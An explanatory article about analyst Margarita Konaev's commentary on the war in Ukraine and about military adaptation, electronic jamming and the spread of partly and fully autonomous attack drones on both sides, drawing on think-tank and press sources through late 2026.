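# Margarita Konaev on drones, autonomy and AI in the war in Ukraine

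## Who Konaev is and what she has written about the war

Margarita (Rita) Konaev is a political scientist who studies military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) and how Russia's armed forces adopt new technology. She was a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and later also became deputy director of analysis there. In the months after the invasion, reporters often called her, and she wrote several essays on how the two armies were fighting.

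Since then drones have come to dominate much of the fighting. The two armies jam each other's radio links, and both now fly drones whose onboard software can do part of the pilot's work. Konaev discusses how fast armies change under this pressure, what pushes drones toward autonomy (the ability to act without a person steering), and what countries outside the war should learn from it.

### Career and research before the invasion

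Konaev studied armed conflict before she turned to AI. According to her CSET staff page, *Margarita Konaev*, she has a doctorate in political science from Notre Dame and held postdoctoral posts at Tufts and the University of Pennsylvania. She also worked at the business research firm Gartner before joining CSET. Her early publications were about insurgents and other non-state fighters, and about urban warfare in the Middle East, Russia and Eurasia. CSET now lists her among its alumni.

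She joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, as an adjunct senior fellow in April 2021 (CNAS, 2021). Her CNAS profile, *Margarita "Rita" Konaev*, still gives her that title, but it may be out of date because it also still places her at CSET. The Atlantic Council's *Margarita Konaev* lists her as a former fellow at that think tank.

One of the oldest items on CSET's list of Konaev's work is an article she wrote with Samuel Bendett, whom International Policy Digest describes as a leading analyst of Russian drones, robotics and military AI. CSET quotes their claim that in military AI "overlooking Russia is a mistake", which they based on a survey of the autonomous systems and information warfare capabilities that Russia had or might soon have. Konaev went on to analyse the national AI strategy that Russia released in October 2019. Her CSET page also includes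 a 2020 report on Russian AI research, which describes Moscow putting more money into universities in the hope of becoming a world leader.

In 2020 Konaev also studied Pentagon spending on autonomy and AI, in two briefs. In the first, she reviewed the US military's research programmes and found autonomy and AI in a wide range of them, including work on uncrewed vehicles, information processing, decision aids and targeting. In the second, she considered how this spending might affect American military power, and proposed that the Pentagon use some of it to study trust between people and machines. She presented the research in a talk at the University of Maryland, CISSM's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, and covered part of it for a wider audience in an article whose headline was about whether commanders would trust their new AI weapons and tools. The line beneath that headline,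 in the author archive Defense One's *Margarita Konaev*, mentions "a key gap" in the Pentagon's efforts. The headline and the second brief's proposal suggest that the gap was research on trust.

*Trusted Partners*, the CSET report of February 2021, addressed that gap by examining what produces trust in human-machine teams and what effects it has. According to the report, the US military was already building AI into its systems and missions while basic questions about such trust remained open. Even with a good algorithm, soldiers may ignore a targeting aid when it is right because they distrust it, or follow it when it is wrong because they trust it too much.

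This earlier work helps explain how Konaev approached the war, though none of it was a forecast. She took Russian technology seriously and tended to look at the people and organisations around a machine as much as at the machine.

### Her public record on the war

These are her known public comments on the war, with one on drones more generally at the end, in order of date:

- 26 February 2022, press comment. Two days into the invasion, in The Economist's *Russia’s Way of Conducting Urban Warfare Bodes Ill for Kyiv* (2022), Konaev explained that a siege has to close every way into a city, or weapons and reinforcements will keep arriving. She expected heavier bombardment.
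- March 2022, podcast interview. The Krulak Center, a US Marine Corps centre for the study of future warfare, had her on in the third week of the war to discuss fighting in cities.
- 4 April 2022, essay. In Foreign Policy's *Russia’s Urban Warfare Predictably Struggles* (2022) she argued that any army would have had trouble in Mariupol, Kharkiv and Kyiv, and that Americans who put it all down to Russian incompetence were overrating themselves.
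- 17 April 2022, press comment. Ioanes (2022), in *Will new weapons shipments change the war for Ukraine?*, quoted her for the news site Vox on the unprecedented speed and quality of Western arms deliveries.
- 6 May 2022, press comment. Al Jazeera (2022) reported that she expected the fighting to drag on through the summer over modest patches of land, with no real incentive for either side to compromise.
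- 9 May 2022, essay. Konaev and Beliakova, in *Can Ukraine’s Military Keep Winning?*, wrote for the journal Foreign Affairs about what Ukraine should do as Russia changed its strategy. The summary in Atlantic Council's *Konaev in Foreign Affairs on Ukraine’s military tactics* (2022) gives the answer as guerrilla tactics.
- 15 May 2022, television interview. She discussed Ukrainian strategy in Government Matters' *Military equipment especially important in this stage of Ukraine war* (2022).
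- 4 June 2022, press comment. In Ioanes (2022), in *How Ukraine’s new weapons reflect a very different battlefield*, she called the fight for the eastern Donbas region "a war of a mile a day" and explained why Ukraine wanted American HIMARS rocket launchers, which could shoot about twice as far as its howitzers.
- June 2022, interview. In RFE/RL's *Why Ukrainian And Russian Forces Are Preparing For A Long War* (2022) she told the American-funded broadcaster that the side able to keep itself supplied for longer would gain the leverage in any settlement.
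- Undated. CNAS lists a piece by her with the title *The Real Key to Victory in Ukraine*, just above the June 2022 interview in what looks like a newest-first order.
- Undated, but before September 2023 by the same reckoning, essay. Konaev and Daniels, in *Agile Ukraine, Lumbering Russia*, compared for Foreign Affairs how the two armies adapt.
- 6 September 2023, essay. Konaev and Daniels (2023), in *The Russians Are Getting Better*, returned to the subject in the same journal.
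- 8 February 2024, press comment. Bergengruen (2024), in *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab*, quoted her for TIME on the spread of military technology.
- 12 April 2024, press comment. Bajak (2024), in *US-China competition to field military drone swarms could fuel global arms race*, quoted her for the Associated Press on swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another through software. The story concerns the United States and China, not Ukraine.

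Nine of these fourteen items date from the first four months of the war and are mostly about cities, artillery, supplies and morale. The full interview with RFE/RL contains nothing on drones or AI. No comment of hers after April 2024 has been found, so this list doesn't include any views she may have on the drones of 2025 and 2026.

Konaev also wrote a report for the research organisation CNA, published in September 2023. Nothing here draws on it.

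Some items on the list deserve more weight than others. In an essay, Konaev chooses the question and explains her reasoning, so a reader can see where an argument fails. Three of the essays have a co-author, so their arguments are not hers alone. An interview is almost as useful, though the reporter chooses the questions and an editor cuts the answers. In June 2022, for example, RFE/RL asked her whether Ukraine could retake the southern city of Kherson. She was "a bit hesitant" to say it could, because attacking a city is extremely violent and causes heavy losses when the other side is committed to holding it. Ukraine did retake Kherson that November, after Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro river. Her doubt looks wrong in hindsight, but because the interview includes her reason, a reader can see that the reason still holds up fairly well. The Russians in the end chose not to hold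 the city.

A reporter who quotes Konaev in one line has talked to her for perhaps half an hour and kept the sentence that suited the story. The wording can also change when the quotation is repeated. In the Associated Press story, the phrase "unchecked spread of swarm technology" is Bajak's own, and the quotation marks open only after it. CSET's published summary puts the whole sentence inside quotation marks, as if Konaev had said all of it. She may well have said "unchecked", but the story does not show it, and the word matters because a warning about unchecked spread is milder than a warning about any spread. A press quotation is therefore decent evidence that she held a certain worry on a certain date, but poor evidence of how confident she was or what she would do about it.

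### Drones, jamming and degrees of autonomy

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle in the air, on land or at sea that a person steers from a distance or that partly steers itself. The word covers very different machines. The Shahed-type attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities every night are among the larger ones. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* puts the usual number at 100 to 200 a night, with several hundred in the rarer massive attacks.

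The FPV, or "first-person view", drone is at the small end of the range. In *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, a discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, a speaker described the kit as a simple quadcopter, a control station, and goggles that show the operator the view from the drone's camera. It costs about $200 to $1,000, flies five to 15 kilometres on average and carries only a small load. It is distinctive because it is cheap enough to use against a single soldier or vehicle. The camera alone no longer sets it apart, since Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, describes Russian long-range drones over Kyiv that now carry cameras too, and film the city as they close in.

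Most such drones depend on radio, which makes them vulnerable to electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to jam, deceive or locate an enemy's equipment. A jammer floods the frequencies that a drone and its pilot share, so the pilot loses the video feed, the controls or both. Drones can also carry jammers. Oleksii Vyskub, Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, told Euromaidan Press that Russia had fitted some Shaheds with a jammer at the rear, meant to disrupt the small interceptor drones that chase them.

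Fibre-optic drones avoid radio jamming by sending the picture and the commands through a thin cable that unwinds behind them as they fly. Russia introduced the type in 2024, according to International Policy Digest, and Ukraine soon copied it. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that by September 2026 fibre-optic models made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. The cable protects the link but does not make the drone more autonomous, and a person still flies it from start to finish.

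Autonomy comes in degrees. Under partial autonomy, software performs individual functions while a person makes the other decisions. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* lists functions that AI already improves in Ukraine, such as recognising targets in drone footage, tracking them, and navigating, including over the last stretch before impact. These systems may operate for a while without direct human control, but they typically do not find, select and attack a target on their own.

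A system that does all of that, with no person deciding on each attack, has full autonomy. The closest thing to an example is the V2U, a small Russian attack drone that appeared at the front in the spring of 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* reports that it flies for up to an hour at 60 kilometres an hour and strikes with a 2.9-kilogram warhead, with no connection to an operator. Ukrainian and allied analysts have based their analysis on crashed drones. The lack of a radio link doesn't quite prove full autonomy, because a crew could load a picture of a particular target before launch and send the drone to find it, in which case a person would still have chosen the target. The V2U is fully autonomous only if it selects its own targets from whatever it encounters.

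Danylo Tsvok, who leads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, said in the Associated Press article *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* (2026) that AI was already helping Ukraine hold territory. Full integration across the battlefield may be several years away, according to the same article.

In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex recalled a strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, well past the usual range of an FPV drone. Mex said that without the extra guidance from software, "we simply could not hit it".

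On a flight like this one, people first decide that a stretch of ground is worth searching, then arm and launch the drone. The pilot steers toward the area by camera, although navigation software can take over some or all of this leg. Somebody then has to find the target in the video. Recognition software can help by marking shapes that resemble vehicles, but under partial autonomy the pilot judges what the shape is and decides whether to attack it.

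Guidance software helps most in the last stretch of a drone's flight. As the drone descends, hills and buildings come between it and the pilot, and it gets closer to any jammer near the target. The pilot's picture breaks up, and a drone without the software will probably miss. According to TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming*, a drone with the software analyses footage from its own camera, compares it with a stored memory of objects and corrects its course, even when the pilot is cut off.

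If the link had failed ten minutes earlier, before Mex had chosen a target, this kind of software would have had nothing to steer toward. A fully autonomous drone would have kept searching, and its software would have had to determine whether a blurred shape was a tank and whether it was Russian.

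## How fast Ukraine and Russia adapt

Military adaptation is how an armed force changes its tactics, equipment or organisation in response to a war it is fighting. Konaev and Owen Daniels, a colleague at CSET, wrote two Foreign Affairs essays about it in 2023. Their opinion of the Russian army improved considerably in the five months between the essays.

### The two essays

On 28 March 2023, when the front had barely moved for months, Konaev and Daniels argued in "Agile Ukraine, Lumbering Russia" that Ukraine stood out for its ability to adapt. Ukrainian soldiers had little experience with advanced weapons, but they moved quickly from point-and-fire Javelin and Stinger missiles to HIMARS rocket launchers, which they used to hit Russian command centres, supplies and ammunition depots. The Ukrainians were also finding new uses for military and commercial drones and were very good at information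 campaigns on social media.

The essay describes a Russian army with bad leadership and terrible morale that had shown little interest in new tactics or technology. It had fixed some of its supply problems and coordinated its troops a little better, but its basic plan was still to send in more men and more firepower. The same army had been fairly nimble in eastern Ukraine in 2014 and in Syria from 2015, so it could evidently learn under some conditions. Dara Massicot, who studies the Russian military, has since suggested in *How Russia Recovered* (2025) that this experience didn't help more because the lessons of Syria never spread beyond the small groups that had fought there.

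In their essay, Konaev and Daniels cautioned Western analysts against assuming that Ukraine's talent for adaptation would give it the advantage in a long war, because Russia had a far larger army and a government that kept accepting enormous losses. An army that learns quickly gets more out of each soldier and shell, but an opponent that can replace its losses may still outlast it.

"The Russians Are Getting Better" came out on 6 September 2023, three months into a Ukrainian counteroffensive that had gone more slowly than Ukraine's allies had hoped. In a passage quoted by the Atlantic Council, it describes Russia's learning as "slow, painful, expensive, and cumbersome", but that learning was producing results. Two of its examples, given in Russia Matters' *Russia Analytical Report, Sept. 5-11, 2023* (2023), are that Russia had revived its electronic warfare and rebuilt its command and control,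 meaning the headquarters, communications and procedures that commanders use to direct their troops. Both changes weakened strengths that the first essay had credited to Ukraine, namely its drones, which jammers bring down, and its HIMARS strikes on command centres.

These changes were slowing Ukraine down, but the essay attributes only part of the delay to them. A large joint attack on a dug-in enemy is hard for any army, and Western weapons had arrived late. Konaev and Daniels continued to praise Ukraine for adopting new technology quickly, and told Western governments to expect a war of attrition, in which each side tries to wear the other down.

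The second essay extends what the first said about Ukraine and corrects what it said about Russia. Some of the Russian adaptation it describes was new by September, but Massicot reports that the Russian military had posted researchers to frontline command posts in 2022 and had a system for learning by early 2023, before or around the time the first essay appeared. Outsiders could hardly have seen much of this, and its effects became obvious only that summer, when Ukraine attacked and the Russian lines mostly held. Konaev had noticed at least one earlier change. In June 2022 she told Ioanes that Russia had reorganised its forces to fight in the Donbas.

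Later work supports the second essay, including its use of the word "expensive". In *Assessing Russian Military Adaptation in 2023*, Kofman (2024) found that Russian forces defended more flexibly and effectively that year but still insisted on holding forward positions and counterattacking aggressively, which led to heavy losses. The revival of Russian electronic warfare was also uneven. A snap inspection of hundreds of Russian systems found defects in 30% of them, according to Massicot, and a Russian military journal attributed 60 to 70% of electronic warfare failures between 2022 and 2024 to malfunctions and the rest to Ukrainian fire.

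### Lost engineers and foreign parts

A year before the first essay, Konaev gave Fortune other reasons to expect Russia to struggle (Vanian, 2022, *Invading Ukraine has upended Russia's A.I. ambitions*). Russia was developing AI for autonomous drones and surveillance, she said, but sanctions on computer chips could make it hard to build the machines. She added that most of Russia's top AI engineers worked in business or universities and were reluctant to join the military, just as few Silicon Valley engineers want to work in the Pentagon's basement. She thought the Chinese company Huawei might hire some of them by offering better pay.

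She also told Politico in 2022, in a comment CSET reproduces, that it was "impossible to overstate" how much investment Russia would lose as foreign technology firms left. She attributed what CSET's summary calls "diminishing tech development" to the brain drain and severed foreign partnerships.

A Russian industry group estimated that 50,000 to 70,000 IT workers had left Russia by late March 2022, and The Moscow Times' *Moscow Says 100K IT Specialists Have Left Russia This Year* (2022) reported an official's figure of about 100,000 by December. Russia Matters excerpts an article by Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Michal Wyrebkowski, who found that Russian imports of critical components also fell in 2022 but were back near pre-war levels by September 2023, with some 98% coming through third countries.

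China has since become the main supplier. According to CSIS's 2026 brief *Russia's Cap on Partner Aid*, China's share of Russia's imports of high-priority goods such as chips, machine tools and batteries rose from 54.3% in 2022 to 84.6% in 2025, when those imports from China were worth $4.21 billion. Many of the parts are Western ones resold by Chinese firms, so Russian factories can keep making weapons they already know how to build. Iran supplied complete Shahed drones and then the right to make them. Russia moved nearly 90% of production home and finished a contract for 6,000 drones ahead of schedule.

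Massicot says Russia is also sharing its combat experience with China, Iran and North Korea. SCSP's *Adaptation War* (2025) describes an adversary bloc in which any member's lessons can spread to the rest.

Konaev's argument has done poorly as a forecast about making drones in large numbers, but her comments were mostly about advanced AI, where the evidence fits them better. CSIS found no sign that Russia is using AI to find targets in the satellite pictures it buys from Chinese firms, although it may have such a system for drone video. Massicot calls Russian investment in AI relatively modest, and says Russian experts have the early 2030s in mind for AI systems that help commanders make decisions.

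None of this proves that the missing engineers are to blame, and CSIS mostly blames rigid institutions. Some capable people clearly stayed, because the V2U drone with its onboard AI would not exist without them.

### How Russia redesigned the Geran

The Geran is Russia's version of the Shahed, and much of its improvement needed no advanced research. The two plants that build it, at Alabuga in Tatarstan and in Izhevsk, rely heavily on commercial electronics. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* (2026) describes a Geran from November 2023 that had a 4G modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail, possibly the work of students at the Alabuga technical college.

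Navigation is the clearest example of each side countering the other. Early Geran drones followed a route programmed before launch and used satellite signals to stay on it. Those signals are weak by the time they arrive, so Ukraine could drown them out or broadcast false ones to send the drones off course. Russia responded by fitting antennas with several receiving elements. Interference reaches each element at a slightly different moment, and the electronics use these differences to cancel signals from the jammer's direction. Four elements can resist three sources of interference and eight can resist seven, so Ukraine needs more jammers in more places.

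The main steps, as CSIS dates them, were these:

- September 2022: the first Gerans in Ukraine carry an Iranian receiver with four elements.
- Mid-2023: a Russian receiver replaces it, also with four.
- February to May 2024: Ukraine's monthly interception rate climbs from 77% to 97%.
- January 2025: a Chinese antenna with its elements in a circle is in use.
- March 2025: a Chinese version has 16 elements, in two rings.
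- June 2025: another Chinese version has 16 in a square, while Russian models with eight and 12 are also flying.
- End of 2025: drones from Izhevsk carry a Russian antenna with 16.

Russia changed the antenna's shape in January 2025 after a mistake in the earlier layout. By March 2024 it was using an eight-element antenna on other weapons, and perhaps on the Geran, that seems to have been two four-element units side by side. An apparent Russian technical report from later that year blamed this layout for the high interception rate and recommended arranging the elements in a circle.

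Dates given by CSIS suggest that Russia delivers new Gerans within weeks but takes much longer to redesign them, although CSIS measures the whole loop between operators and engineers in weeks. Ukraine shot down one Geran on 15 October 2025 with a satellite receiver that the factory had installed on 8 October. But about eight months passed between Ukraine's best month and the circular antenna, and the modem that someone taped on in November 2023 became standard equipment only by early 2025. That is still quick for a weapons programme. The Geran remains vulnerable to jamming, however. A Ukrainian Air Force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks.

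Swapping parts can also improve a drone only so far. A jet engine doubled the drone's top speed to about 300 miles an hour, but the old Iranian airframe was too weak for it. In 2026 Russia introduced two models with new airframes, the Geran-4 and Geran-5. By August, according to Ukrainian intelligence, it had stopped making the earlier jet version.

### Rival accounts of who adapts better

Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, thinks wars are won by changes such as rebuilding a production line in wartime. In *Russia's Adaptation Advantage* (2024), he distinguishes tactical adaptation, which is learning on the battlefield, from strategic adaptation, which changes national policy and how a state uses its resources. He found that Ukraine was better at tactical adaptation and Russia was better at strategic adaptation.

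On this account, Ukrainian units come up with ideas quickly, but Ukraine has trouble spreading them through its entire army. Russian officers are reluctant to report failure, so lessons take longer to reach the top, but the military and a large arms industry then apply them everywhere. If that is right, a Ukrainian invention may give a few brigades an advantage for some months, while the Russian answer eventually reaches the whole front. Ryan concluded that Russia would keep improving as the war went on, and that Ukraine could lose without a proper Western response.

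The Geran gives this view some support. In the summer of 2025 Russia began fitting these drones with radios that relay signals from drone to drone, and by early 2026 every series from both plants was part of the network.

Russia's reliance on Starlink, the American satellite internet service, counts against Ryan's view that Russia has the advantage in national planning. Russian units used Starlink illicitly for communications and drones, though analysts had pointed out the danger for years. When its owner, SpaceX, cut them off in February 2026, Russia's own commercial satellites could not handle the drone video. By March, 16 satellites of a planned replacement had been launched, against a goal of 156 by the end of the year. CSIS presents this as a case of institutional rigidity, but it is also a failure of national planning. Ukraine, meanwhile, has shown that it can spread a good idea. Volunteers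 began work in 2016 on Delta, a digital map that combines satellite images, drone video and reports from the front, and the whole force had adopted it by August 2024.

Ukraine may no longer lead even in battlefield adaptation. Tactical leaders cited in CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* put Russia slightly ahead in tactical adaptation, partly because it now records new methods and shares them across the entire front.

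Massicot gives the fullest explanation of how Russia came to do this. She divides military learning into five steps: gaining combat experience, analysing it, making recommendations, spreading them and putting them into practice. Researchers at the front interview troops and study commanders' logs, and their reports go to headquarters, academies and arms firms. More than 20 commissions in Moscow work to carry out the recommendations. In three years the military has made over 450 interim changes to its combat manuals.

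This account is useful because it explains why artillery, drones and training all improved over the same period, and why Russia may go on learning after the war. Egmont Institute's *Beyond Lessons Learned* goes further and calls Russia's learning system its most important military innovation since 2022. But commissions and revised manuals are only evidence of effort, and Massicot acknowledges that the last step often fails. For example, Russian research on combat medicine has advanced a good deal, but field hospitals reuse syringes.

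Fabrizio Minniti and Giangiuseppe Pili see a deeper obstacle than poor follow-through. In *Russia's Selective Adaptation*, a 2026 commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, they argue that Russian forces change their tactics and technology quickly but barely change how they command, because the Kremlin regards initiative among lower officers as a political threat. Senior officers do well by complying. Russia also lacks a professional corps of sergeants who could take over when officers die. As a result, its drones find more targets, at greater distances, than its commanders can rank and coordinate strikes against.

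Russian regimental staff have described the same bottleneck. In remarks that CSIS quotes, they said companies have effectively no command of their own and the battalion above them makes the decisions. New targeting software has reportedly cut the time from finding a target to striking it from hours to minutes, but it works around the approval process and does so mainly in selected units.

Massicot reports that junior officers are getting more freedom to plan, and that some now learn to work out for themselves how to reach an objective, but Minniti and Pili, writing for RUSI, say that attempts to loosen command remain limited. Both could be right, since a lieutenant may take the new course and then serve under a battalion commander who ignores it. Evidence of how often junior officers act without permission in combat would settle the question, but neither piece has much.

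The RUSI argument is less convincing about the front as a whole. Minniti and Pili think Russia fails to turn local successes into decisive ones mainly because of its command system, and less because of Ukrainian resistance. But Ukraine, which gives its frontline units more freedom, did not break through in 2023 either. Massicot has a simpler explanation that applies to both armies. Drones watch the battlefield so closely that any large armoured force comes under attack when it gathers.

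### Speed, scale and level

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as adaptation. Konaev and Daniels's first essay looked largely at how soldiers used weapons, an area where Ukraine was far ahead. Ryan looks at how widely a state applies a lesson, and Massicot looks at whether its army has a means of continuing to learn. RUSI counts better drones and tactics as adaptation, but doesn't think they transform an army that keeps the same people making the decisions. All four could accept the same history of the Geran and still disagree about whether Russia adapts well.

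Adapting quickly matters most when a countermeasure is about to make a weapon useless, as Ukrainian air defences nearly did to the Geran in May 2024. How much a fix helps depends on scale, because a better antenna changes little if only a dozen drones have it.

So far scale has brought Russia less than Ryan feared. Its deployed force grew to more than 700,000 but made no major breakthroughs, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. CSIS reports that by mid-2026 Russia had suffered 1.4 million casualties and Ukraine had gained the initiative, striking at least 100 kilometres inside Russia more than 400 times since the start of the year. But scale has kept Russia in a war that many observers in 2022 expected it to lose. This is close to the limit on adaptation that Konaev and Daniels described in their first essay.

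A separate RUSI commentary proposes measuring adaptation by how long a damaged military system takes to work well enough to be useful again, which accounts for both speed and scale. By that measure, Russia did fairly well with its command posts in 2023 and badly with its satellite links in 2026.

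## Whether jamming pushes drones toward autonomy

Better antennas kept satellite navigation working on the Geran. Many people who follow the war expect jamming to eventually have a larger effect, by pushing both armies toward drones that need no outside signal. Konaev and Daniels wrote in 2023 that Russia had revived its electronic warfare, but no article, interview or press comment has turned up in which Konaev connects jamming with autonomy, so the arguments on both sides come from other people.

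### From a jammed link to a drone that guides itself

Most drones depend on a radio link that a jammer can cut. Depending on their programming, some then fly on and others turn back toward the last place where they had a signal, a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret told Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*. Secret's unit can switch the jammer on and off to keep a drone of the second kind circling until it runs out of fuel.

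Software that can finish the flight alone makes this kind of jamming much less useful. Kateryna Bondar, in a 2025 study for CSIS, described portable Russian jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. Recognition software once worked from about 300 metres, at the edge of that zone. By the time of her study, its range averaged one kilometre in combat and reached two in ideal conditions. The pilot can therefore pick the target while the picture is still clear, and the software takes over before the drone enters the jammed zone.

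So far this argument supports only partial autonomy, because a person still picks the target. For it to support full autonomy, jamming must cut the link before the pilot has found anything to attack, and this does happen. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko 2025), a review for the Institute for the Study of War, cites the head of a Ukrainian drone company who complained in the summer of 2024 that Russia was jamming along the front line instead of near the target. Pilots had trouble keeping contact with their drones from launch.

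Even then, the remedy may be simple. The VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian guidance systems, has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area. The pilot can then look for a target on the other side.

### Why more autonomy may be unavoidable

The case is strongest for long-range drones. To reach targets deep in Russia, Ukrainian drones have to cross a belt of electronic warfare about 60 kilometres wide along the border, and a control cable could not stretch the 1,250 kilometres that one operator described to Bondar. An industry representative told her that some of these drones use an onboard computer to compare the ground below with stored satellite and terrain data.

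Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky on defence technology, expects the need for such methods to grow. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), he predicted that jamming would eventually make satellite navigation impossible across all of Russia, as it already has in Ukraine. Ukraine would then need another way to guide its deep strikes.

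Jamming may already be pushing Russia toward autonomous drones in its attacks on Kyiv. On 2 December 2026, Russian drones killed at least nine people and injured 49 in and around the city. Beskrestnov wrote that day that one electronic warfare "dome" over the capital stops Shaheds from navigating to their targets by satellite, and that another stops those steered by radio. According to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, he blamed the hits on Shaheds with autonomous guidance, which now strike practically "at random".

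This fits the argument well. After jamming defeated the drones that depend on a signal, Russia continued the attack with drones that don't need one. But in September Beskrestnov was still saying it was only a matter of time before Shaheds used AI to identify targets, so the guidance he meant in December may do little more than keep the drone on course. If Russia was aiming at particular targets, the random hits on a large city also suggest that the guidance works poorly.

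Ukraine's shortage of soldiers may also push it toward autonomy. Bondar's interviewees in the military and industry repeatedly told her that the aim was to replace people in direct combat with machines, since Russia has far more troops. Remotely controlled machines can also do this. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, all steered remotely, and no infantry. A shortage of soldiers therefore favours autonomy only when pilots are scarce too. They probably are, because flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice, while a soldier can learn to use the guidance software in 30 minutes to a day.

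Some people close to the industry have little doubt that drones will become more autonomous. "AI-driven drones will make electronic warfare helpless in the future," a source named Martynov told CEPA, a Washington think tank. CEPA also found American experts who doubted that either side had got very far. In October 2026, Maksym Savanevskyi gave LB.ua an interview headlined *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("It is no longer possible to stop the development"). He is communications director of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules for drones and would profit if the headline were true.

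McAuliffe (2026) makes a similar forecast in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, but as a warning. She worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting altogether.

### Cheaper answers and unreliable software

When radio links began to fail, the two armies turned mainly to fibre-optic drones rather than AI. Stepanenko, who worked from public statements, combat footage and press reports, found that neither was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025. Both had been developing machine vision, which lets a drone store an image of a target and follow it, since at least mid-2023, but had trouble making it work at the front. Fibre-optic drones relied on wire guidance, which is decades old, and were simple enough to produce in large numbers.

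Vivdych reported that fibre-optic drones had grown to a 70% share in Ukraine's National Guard, which also suggests that jamming doesn't lead straight to autonomy. If it did, most of that growth should have been in self-guiding drones rather than ones controlled through a cable. However, the Guard is only one of Ukraine's forces, and its choice of drones doesn't show how often they hit their targets.

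A drone guided by cable can also carry better electronics. *Speed and Risk* (2026) cites a technician in central Ukraine who said that his side uses the hollow core of the cable spool for avionics, while the Russians fill it with explosives.

In Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works*, a Ukrainian electronic warfare commander argues that fibre-optic drones leave jammers with nothing to disrupt. If so, each one that either army buys makes jamming at the front less important and reduces the pressure toward autonomy.

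There are other cheap ways to counter jamming. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes control links, built from commercial parts, that hop between frequencies. Jamming these links has not disabled Ukraine's fleet of small drones, although the video signal remains a serious weakness for both sides. Russia is also still improving its antennas. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*, reported that Russia was expected to introduce models with 20 receiving elements that September, up from 16 a year earlier.

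Cheap ways around jamming may not work for long. "Any advantage you get is temporary," the electronic warfare analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk. That presumably applies to cables too, although countering them would take something other than a radio jammer.

The software has disappointed some users. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks onto an armoured vehicle, then veers off at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" in May 2025. The manufacturer said that it usually worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances, but that it had trouble following moving targets and that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away.

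This is hard to reconcile with Bondar's numbers. She reports that guidance software raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Her figures come from interviews, and she writes that people from several military organisations and companies agreed on them. But some of these companies sell the software, and agreement among interviewees is weaker evidence than a count of hits and misses. Bondar also calls the gain three- to fourfold, although the midpoints of her two ranges, 15% and 75%, imply fivefold. For a highly skilled pilot, who hits 30–50% of the time without the software, the success rate would only about double.

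The higher rate may count only flights in which the drone got close enough to lock on. Part of the manufacturer's complaint was that quadcopters often don't get that far, so both accounts could be right. The software would then be good at finishing attacks but do little for drones that pilots lose on the way. The accounts would still differ on range, since Bondar's one-kilometre average for recognising targets is at least twice what the manufacturer thought FPV cameras could manage. Different cameras or test conditions may explain the difference.

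### How autonomous the drones are in late 2026

Bondar found partial autonomy in Ukraine but no full autonomy. Even partial autonomy was rare at first. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

Partial autonomy has since become more common. An analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment said in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) that Ukraine was increasingly using drones that can complete an attack after jamming cuts the link. Valle (2026) reported in June, in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming is forcing AI drones forward in Ukraine"), that pilots still flew the drones by hand until the last part of the flight. Valle adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

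Three weeks later a Russian drone came closer to it than any that outsiders had documented killing civilians. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, sets out why Ukrainian investigators think it chose its own target:

- The Molniyas that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
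- This one flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting.
- Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage, of a type that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer was not encrypted. It held images of the terrain and code that listed the kinds of object to attack.

The investigators believe that operators sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software was trained to pick out propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and never reached a tank.

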